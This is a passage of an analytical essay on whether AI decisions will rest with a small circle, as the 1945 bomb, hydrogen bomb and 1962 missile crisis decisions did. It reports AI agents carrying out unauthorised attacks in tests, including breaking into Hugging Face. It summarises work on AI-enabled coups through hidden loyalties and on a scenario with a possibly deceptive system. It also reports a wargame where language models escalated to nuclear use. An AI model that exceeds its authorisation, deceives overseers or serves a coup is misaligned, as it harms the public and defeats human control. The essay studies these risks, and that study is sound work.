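Many people besides the frameworks' final deciders took part in these decisions, at least by producing the evidence. Both companies also have channels for employees to report suspected breaches of the safety rules. In March Anthropic published an expanded version of its reporting policy, which includes a way to make informal inquiries about possible violations. Using these channels can make a problem harder for managers to ignore, but it doesn't give employees a vote on the response.

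Some employees have gone to the press. In November, more than two dozen people with knowledge of internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to Axios, whose report Exame summarises. They described unreleased models that were more capable than any on the market and harder to control in tests. The options under discussion included keeping future frontier models inside the companies and no longer training more advanced versions. Neither company had announced such a decision for its next generation of models. Two days before the report, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, publicly argued for limiting the most powerful systems until people could reliably control them.

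So the public learned about these options while the companies were still debating them, and a senior insider took a position openly. That is good evidence that the circle of decision-makers isn't closed. But it doesn't show that staff can stop a release, and the people who talk to journalists may differ from those who stay silent.

Outside testers can contradict a company's own findings. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best followed people's intentions and limits. Both findings may be correct because they come from different tests. A model might leave the security systems around a cyber exercise alone in one test and still attack a software supplier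 in another. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's figures would have concluded, without qualification, that Astra was safer than Sol in this respect.

OpenAI had promised in August that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model. Under its framework, outside evaluations are one source of evidence for the Safety Advisory Group, and the company seeks them when it thinks a release warrants them and good testers are available. The testers can therefore advise the company but cannot block a release.

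The law puts firmer obligations on the companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, a much lower threshold than in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI must report certain safety incidents to the authorities, document its risk assessments and keep its published rules up to date.

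For Europe, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversees these risks. The company's section on who is responsible does not mention a regulator that must approve a release. For further detail, it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, under which the CEO or a designee decides. California and the EU have made it easier to find out how OpenAI handles risk and to hold it to its own procedures, but on this evidence they have not moved the final decision out of the company.

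### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data. Outsiders knew something of this by 24 November, because the company had told Axios about a delay. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the postponement, and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard before training the next generation.

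Reports differ on what Anthropic had stopped. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes both a training delay and a pause in general releases. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, also mentions the delay to pre-training, as does UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), which adds that smaller research runs continued. The reports therefore give good support for a training delay but not for a complete halt. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones.

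The delay shows that a company can slow down after giving up its promise to do so. It also shows how much now depends on the company's own judgment, since Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January. Anthropic also had new owners to consider, having listed its shares on 19 November. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the share price jumped on news of the delay, but investors might react differently to a longer one that cost the company customers.

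Amodei does not think that such voluntary measures are enough. In the same essay, he proposed a federal law requiring companies to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous. That would give someone outside the company the power to refuse, which no outsider had in OpenAI's decisions on Astra. But Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI.

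## How far the two cases carry over to transformative AI

The argument from 1945 and 1962 to AI has four steps:

1. In both cases a few people settled the matter.
2. The circle stayed small because of secrecy, haste, the executive's power to act without wider consent, and a shortage of experts.
3. These conditions may also hold when someone first has to decide what to do with transformative AI.
4. Those first decisions may therefore be just as narrow.

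This conclusion is modest because it holds as long as small-circle decisions about AI are possible. Most people who draw the comparison want to conclude that such decisions are likely. That would require that the conditions in the two cases caused the decisions to be made by so few people, and that those conditions are likely to return.

The claim that a few people made the decisions holds up fairly well, with a qualification for each case. In 1945 the few had the power to decide but mostly let existing plans go ahead. In 1962 there was one circle in Washington and another in Moscow, and officers in Cuba and at sea could have undone the work of both. It is harder to establish what kept the circles small. Two cases are not enough for that, but two other American decisions about nuclear weapons help.

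### The hydrogen bomb and the Atomic Energy Act

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off the fusion of light nuclei, and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. After the Soviet Union tested a fission bomb in August 1949, some American scientists and officials wanted to build a hydrogen bomb as fast as possible. According to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the government debated this in secret, at first mainly within the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that had taken over the bomb project. Supporters thought that the Soviet Union would eventually build a hydrogen bomb, and that giving up the weapon would make the United States a second-class power at best.

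The General Advisory Committee (1949), made up of scientists and engineers who advised the Commission, discussed the matter in Washington on 29 and 30 October. Eight of its nine members attended. Three of them (Oppenheimer, Fermi and Conant) had also been among the advisers in 1945. The committee consulted the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a State Department official and Admiral Parsons, who had worked on the first bombs at Los Alamos.

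All eight opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The Nuclear Museum quotes Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi, who called it a weapon that in practical effect was "almost one of genocide". Most also argued that if the Soviet Union built one, America's stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation.

The Commission was divided and sent the question to Truman. In its report, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, it warned him that Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was about to act. Some committee members had just come back enthusiastic from Berkeley and Los Alamos. Truman asked three men for advice: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, the Secretary of Defense, and David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman. On 31 January 1950 he ordered the work to go ahead.

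The eight scientists, five commissioners, two secretaries and the President make sixteen participants, about as many as in 1945. But they had about five months, and they considered the main alternative much more seriously than the 1945 group had considered a demonstration. A small group can evidently examine a real alternative, although Truman still chose the weapon. The members of Congress who knew about the debate mostly pushed for the bomb, so a wider circle would not obviously have been more cautious.

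Many more people shaped the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Interim Committee discussed a bill for a post-war commission in July 1945, and a version of it reached Congress in October. Scientists from the project's laboratories campaigned publicly against it, partly because they thought it gave the armed forces too much influence. A Senate committee under Brien McMahon held hearings and produced a rival bill. Both houses passed an amended version, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. The Act created a commission of five civilians and the joint congressional committee that later pressed for the hydrogen bomb.

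Even when hundreds of legislators vote on a bill, only a small group may know important facts about it. Most members of Congress had never heard of the Quebec Agreement, Roosevelt and Churchill's secret pact on atomic weapons, when they passed an act that largely ended the exchange of atomic information with Britain.

| Decision | Secrecy | Time available | Could the executive act alone? | Size of the circle |
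|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the bomb, 1945 | Very high | 11 weeks from the Interim Committee's first meeting to the order | Yes | About 15 |
| Response to the missiles, 1962 | High for a week; the Jupiter promise stayed secret | 13 days | Yes | 13 official members; 9 for the secret trade |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | High, though news of the debate leaked | About 5 months | Yes | About 16, with pressure from a congressional committee |
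| Atomic Energy Act, 1945–46 | Low for the bill, high for technical and diplomatic facts | About 10 months | No, it needed a law | Congress, with public hearings and lobbying |

Few people understood atomic energy in any of the four cases, so a shortage of experts does not by itself keep a circle small. In 1946 the shortage helped widen the circle, because senators needed to hear from the scientists. Haste also seems less important than the missile crisis alone suggests, since the hydrogen bomb decision took months and still involved nearly as small a circle as the other narrow cases. The clearest difference between 1946 and the other cases is that the President could order an attack, a blockade or a weapons programme, but he could not pass a law. Secrecy differed too, and four cases are too few to separate its effect from that of executive authority.

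### Choosing cases because they were narrow

The bombing of Hiroshima and the missile crisis are famous partly because so few people held so much power. Readers who start from these cases will find that decisions made by a few people tend to be secret and hurried, but to predict anything about AI, they need to know how often secret and hurried decisions are made by only a few people.

Most small-circle decisions can be secret and hurried even when most secret and hurried decisions are made by wider groups. Suppose a government makes 100 major decisions, 10 of them in a small circle. Nine of those 10 are secret and hurried, but so are 27 of the other 90. Someone who studies only the small-circle decisions will find secrecy and haste in 90 per cent of them. Yet only 9 of the 36 secret and hurried decisions, or 25 per cent, were made in a small circle. These numbers are invented, and nobody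 has compiled the real ones.

The hydrogen bomb decision does not solve this problem, because it is also a well-known narrow decision. The 1946 act helps more, because it involved more people, even though the President, many of the scientists and the technology were the same. But one such case is not enough to tell how common wider decisions are.

### What scholars take from the nuclear comparison

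*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works usually justify the comparison by the scale of the possible harm, the technology's civilian and military uses, and its strategic importance. They also agree on many of the differences. AI is software with uses throughout the economy, it develops fast, private companies lead the work, and there is no shared understanding of its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima.

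Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful despite these differences because it provides concepts such as deterrence, warnings about failed policies, and examples of ambitious proposals that politicians once took seriously. She is right that these uses don't require AI to closely resemble the bomb. But the argument from small circles is a prediction, and the size of a committee in 1945 is evidence about the size of one in 2030 only if both have similar causes.

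Some of the studies Hatz reviews deal directly with secrecy. Katja Grace studied Leo Szilard's efforts in the 1930s and 1940s to keep fission research secret and found that they had limited or ambiguous success. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied the attempts to put atomic energy under international control, argue that secrecy can badly damage deliberation inside organisations and the trust that cooperation needs. They add that between 1944 and 1951 leaders considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive, such as giving an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. If AI causes a similar shock, the circle of people involved in decisions could widen quickly, as it did after August 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that their study covers a single case and that the historical record may be biased.

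Ord (2022) writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that a Soviet spy sent Moscow a summary of the British report on the bomb in September 1941, at about the same time as American scientists saw the report and possibly before. Because of such spying, Stalin knew about the bomb in 1945, while most of the American officials working on Japan's surrender did not. Ord expects the key ideas behind powerful AI to leak within two months to two years, even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos. If AI companies keep secrets equally badly, secrecy might still exclude the public and most of the government without slowing a determined rival much.

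Ord also relates that Bush told the atomic scientists not to consider or suggest policy. He thinks this was a large mistake, because the scientists had thought harder about the consequences than the politicians had. He thinks the government should have asked them for written advice, which it could then ignore. His account is not always reliable on who decided what. He lists using the bomb among Truman's decisions and writes that Byrnes stopped Szilard's petition, although it is better documented that the petition went through Compton and Groves. Lessons for AI can repeat errors like these from older histories.

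Another warning is that a country can race against a rival that is not really competing. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, but Germany decided against a full-scale programme in 1942. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned after learning in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, and he was the only scientist to leave for that reason. In the late 1950s American analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By 1961 intelligence had found four, while the United States had about forty.

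Ord thinks racing Germany was reasonable given what people knew at the time. That is hard to dispute for 1942, but continuing for the same reason in 1945 is much harder to defend. A small, secretive group also finds it especially hard to correct a mistaken belief that it is in a race, because the evidence against that belief may be secret too. AI developers are better informed than the scientists of 1942 in one respect, because they can try the models their rivals release. They cannot try unreleased models, so a company could still hurry in response to a system that a competitor does not actually have.

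### Private owners

The American government owned the bomb and decided how to use it. Companies built and ran many of the Manhattan Project's facilities, but under government contract. With frontier AI, the companies own the systems and have mostly made the main decisions themselves, as they did in 2026.

Competition between AI companies changes the number of small circles making decisions more than the size of each circle. Truman could have stopped the use of the bomb because nobody else had one, but no chief executive can stop transformative AI if several companies are close to building it. Suppose that six companies each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is about 47 per cent (1 − 0.9⁶). Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If the companies all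 relied on the same flawed tests, the figure would be closer to 10 per cent, but they would tend to go wrong together.

Private ownership also weakens the part of the argument about executive authority. A president's power over weapons rests on the constitution and long practice, while a chief executive's rests on company rules that a board can change and a legislature can override, as Congress did for a whole industry in 1946. On the other hand, a president answers to voters and Congress, and a chief executive to a board and investors. A government could take control of AI development, which would make the situation much more like that of 1945.

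### Many choices and no single moment of use

On a few days of the missile crisis, Kennedy clearly had to choose, whereas AI development is a series of smaller choices about which system to train, how to test it, whether staff may use it and whether to sell it. The atomic bomb is more like AI in this respect, because it is hard to find a moment when Truman decided to use it. With both the bomb and AI, people can commit themselves gradually without anyone weighing the whole course of action.

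With the hydrogen bomb, for example, Truman did more than ask for information before deciding. His letter to Lilienthal, summarised in *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman* (1950), ordered the Commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible. Foster later recalled, in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of Defense (Foster)*, that the letter also ordered work on the means of delivery to proceed at the same time. Truman's announcement that day, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), was even less specific, describing the order as continuing work "on all forms of atomic weapons".

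Some officials saw the risk. *NSC 68*, a National Security Council strategy review that Truman ordered on the same day, quotes a question from an earlier paper about whether a feasibility programme "prejudges the more fundamental decisions" about what to do if a test succeeded. The United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952 and went on to stockpile the weapons. The government could still have decided against an arsenal after the test, but opponents then had to argue against a weapon that existed. An AI company is in a similar position when it has paid for a training run and has a working model it could sell.

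A decision made in 1942 may be a closer parallel to AI training than the decision to bomb Hiroshima. Ord describes how Edward Teller, then working with Oppenheimer on bomb designs, noticed that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Oppenheimer reported this to Arthur Compton, and after further calculations the group concluded, correctly, that it could not happen. But secrecy prevented outside review, and Ord points out that the physicists had a motive to reach a reassuring answer, because they wanted their country to have the bomb. He doubts that a handful of scientists should have settled the question for everyone.

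Good physicists could also be wrong about such things. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb test would release the energy of 5 million tons of TNT. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing, but it did, and the explosion was three times as large as predicted. In both cases the test itself was dangerous, and the people best able to judge the danger also wanted to go ahead. The same could be true of training a powerful AI system, or of using it inside a company before anyone outside knows it exists.

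### Whether the few would still need the many

By Ord's figures, the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, and because turnover was high, around 500,000 worked on it at some point. Between 6,000 and 10,000 were scientists. If AI systems could do most of this kind of work, a small group might be able to both make a decision and carry it out.

Losing this check might matter less than one would expect from the numbers, because most of the 500,000 did not know what they were building and could not have objected to it. The scientists had more leverage. They were scarce, some of them knew the project's purpose, and the work would have struggled if many had left with Rotblat. AI researchers are in a similar position now. Companies need them, and some have talked to the press about decisions that worried them. They would lose much of that leverage if AI systems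 could replace them.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take this reasoning furthest in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. The paper argues that AI could remove this obstacle if a leader openly built systems loyal to him personally, if someone gave systems a hidden loyalty, or if a few people had sole access to AI abilities useful in a coup, such as planning and cyberattacks.

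The missile crisis shows that people who do not simply follow orders can be dangerous as well as useful. On 27 October 1962, one of Savitsky's colleagues may have stopped him from firing a nuclear torpedo, but Soviet officers also shot down an American aircraft without asking Moscow. AI systems that followed orders exactly would not shoot down an aircraft without permission, but they might fire a torpedo if a commander like Savitsky ordered it. Present systems do not always follow orders exactly, as OpenAI found when its agents broke into Hugging Face. A small group that replaced its staff with AI might therefore have less control over events than it expected.

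### AI advisers inside the circle

AI could also change how a small group reasons. Leaders might ask a model to assess a rival, predict its next move or compare options. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival states in a nuclear crisis, over 21 games and 329 turns. He based the states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union between about 1958 and 1962, with a young, Harvard-educated president leading one and an unpredictable premier of humble origins leading the other.

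On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, described in words without numbers. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was accidental.

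At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each of three levels.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

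Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when accidents pushed its already extreme choices to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight concession options. Opponents backed down after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions.

Deadlines changed how GPT-5.2 played. Without one, it was cautious and lost all four of its matches against the other models. With one, it won six out of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons every time. In 1962 McNamara could drop his deadline for an air strike once it had passed, but Payne's models could not, because their deadline ended the game.

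The results are weaker evidence about real crises than they appear from the percentages. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario. The models were also soon out of date. The scoring is a larger problem. On each turn, territory moved towards the side that had chosen the more extreme action, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that made a concession was likely to lose ground automatically. In 1962 the two leaders could exchange concessions in private, but Payne describes no way for his players to agree on such an exchange. He suggests that the models' training, or a fear of losing credibility, may explain why they never conceded, but the rules could explain much of it.

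The models also played leaders rather than advisers. A president who asks for advice can reject it, as Kennedy did on 27 October. The study is most useful as a warning about inconsistency, since the same model recommended restraint or nuclear attack depending on how Payne described the situation. An official who wanted a particular answer might get it by mentioning a deadline. A model could still be a useful critic if leaders asked it to find flaws in their plan. But committee members who all consulted the same model would share its errors, as they would share the errors in a single briefing.

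### Concentrated or dispersed control

Davidson and his co-authors expect that AI could give a few people decisive power. The *AI 2027* scenario, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, depicts this happening. A leading company uses AI to speed up its own AI research and pulls ahead within months. A joint committee of company leaders and government officials then has to decide whether to keep using a system that may be deceiving them, while a Chinese project is close behind. The scenario has two endings, depending on what the committee decides. The committee's situation closely resembles 1945 and 1962 combined, with a secret technology, a rival and very little time.

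In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect thousands of firms, agencies and professions, rather than a small circle, to decide what AI does to society, and to have time to correct mistakes. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them. They think the last step will limit AI's effects because people and institutions change slowly. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that trying to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands would create the concentration of power that others fear.

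The two sides disagree mainly about how fast AI will advance. If AI makes AI research much faster, one company could gain a large lead before the rest of society has adapted, and its early decisions might be very hard to reverse. If the need for experiments, computing power and real-world testing slows research, competitors will probably stay close, and no single committee will have much to decide alone. Neither the bomb nor the missile crisis is evidence about this, because nuclear weapons could not improve themselves.

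Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about jobs, medicine and most of the economy, where a system has little effect until many people adopt it. Their argument is weaker for uses that do not depend on adoption. The agents that attacked Hugging Face caused harm outside OpenAI during a test, before any customer had chosen to use them. A company can also use a model for its own research without asking anyone else to change how they work.

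Both sides could therefore be right about different decisions. The decision to let AI prescribe drugs in hospitals will depend on doctors, regulators, insurers and patients, and nobody could settle it in a week. But a few people can still decide whether a developer trains a particular system, or lets it help develop the next one, even if the rest of the economy changes slowly. Slow adoption would give others more time to respond to that decision, if they knew about it.
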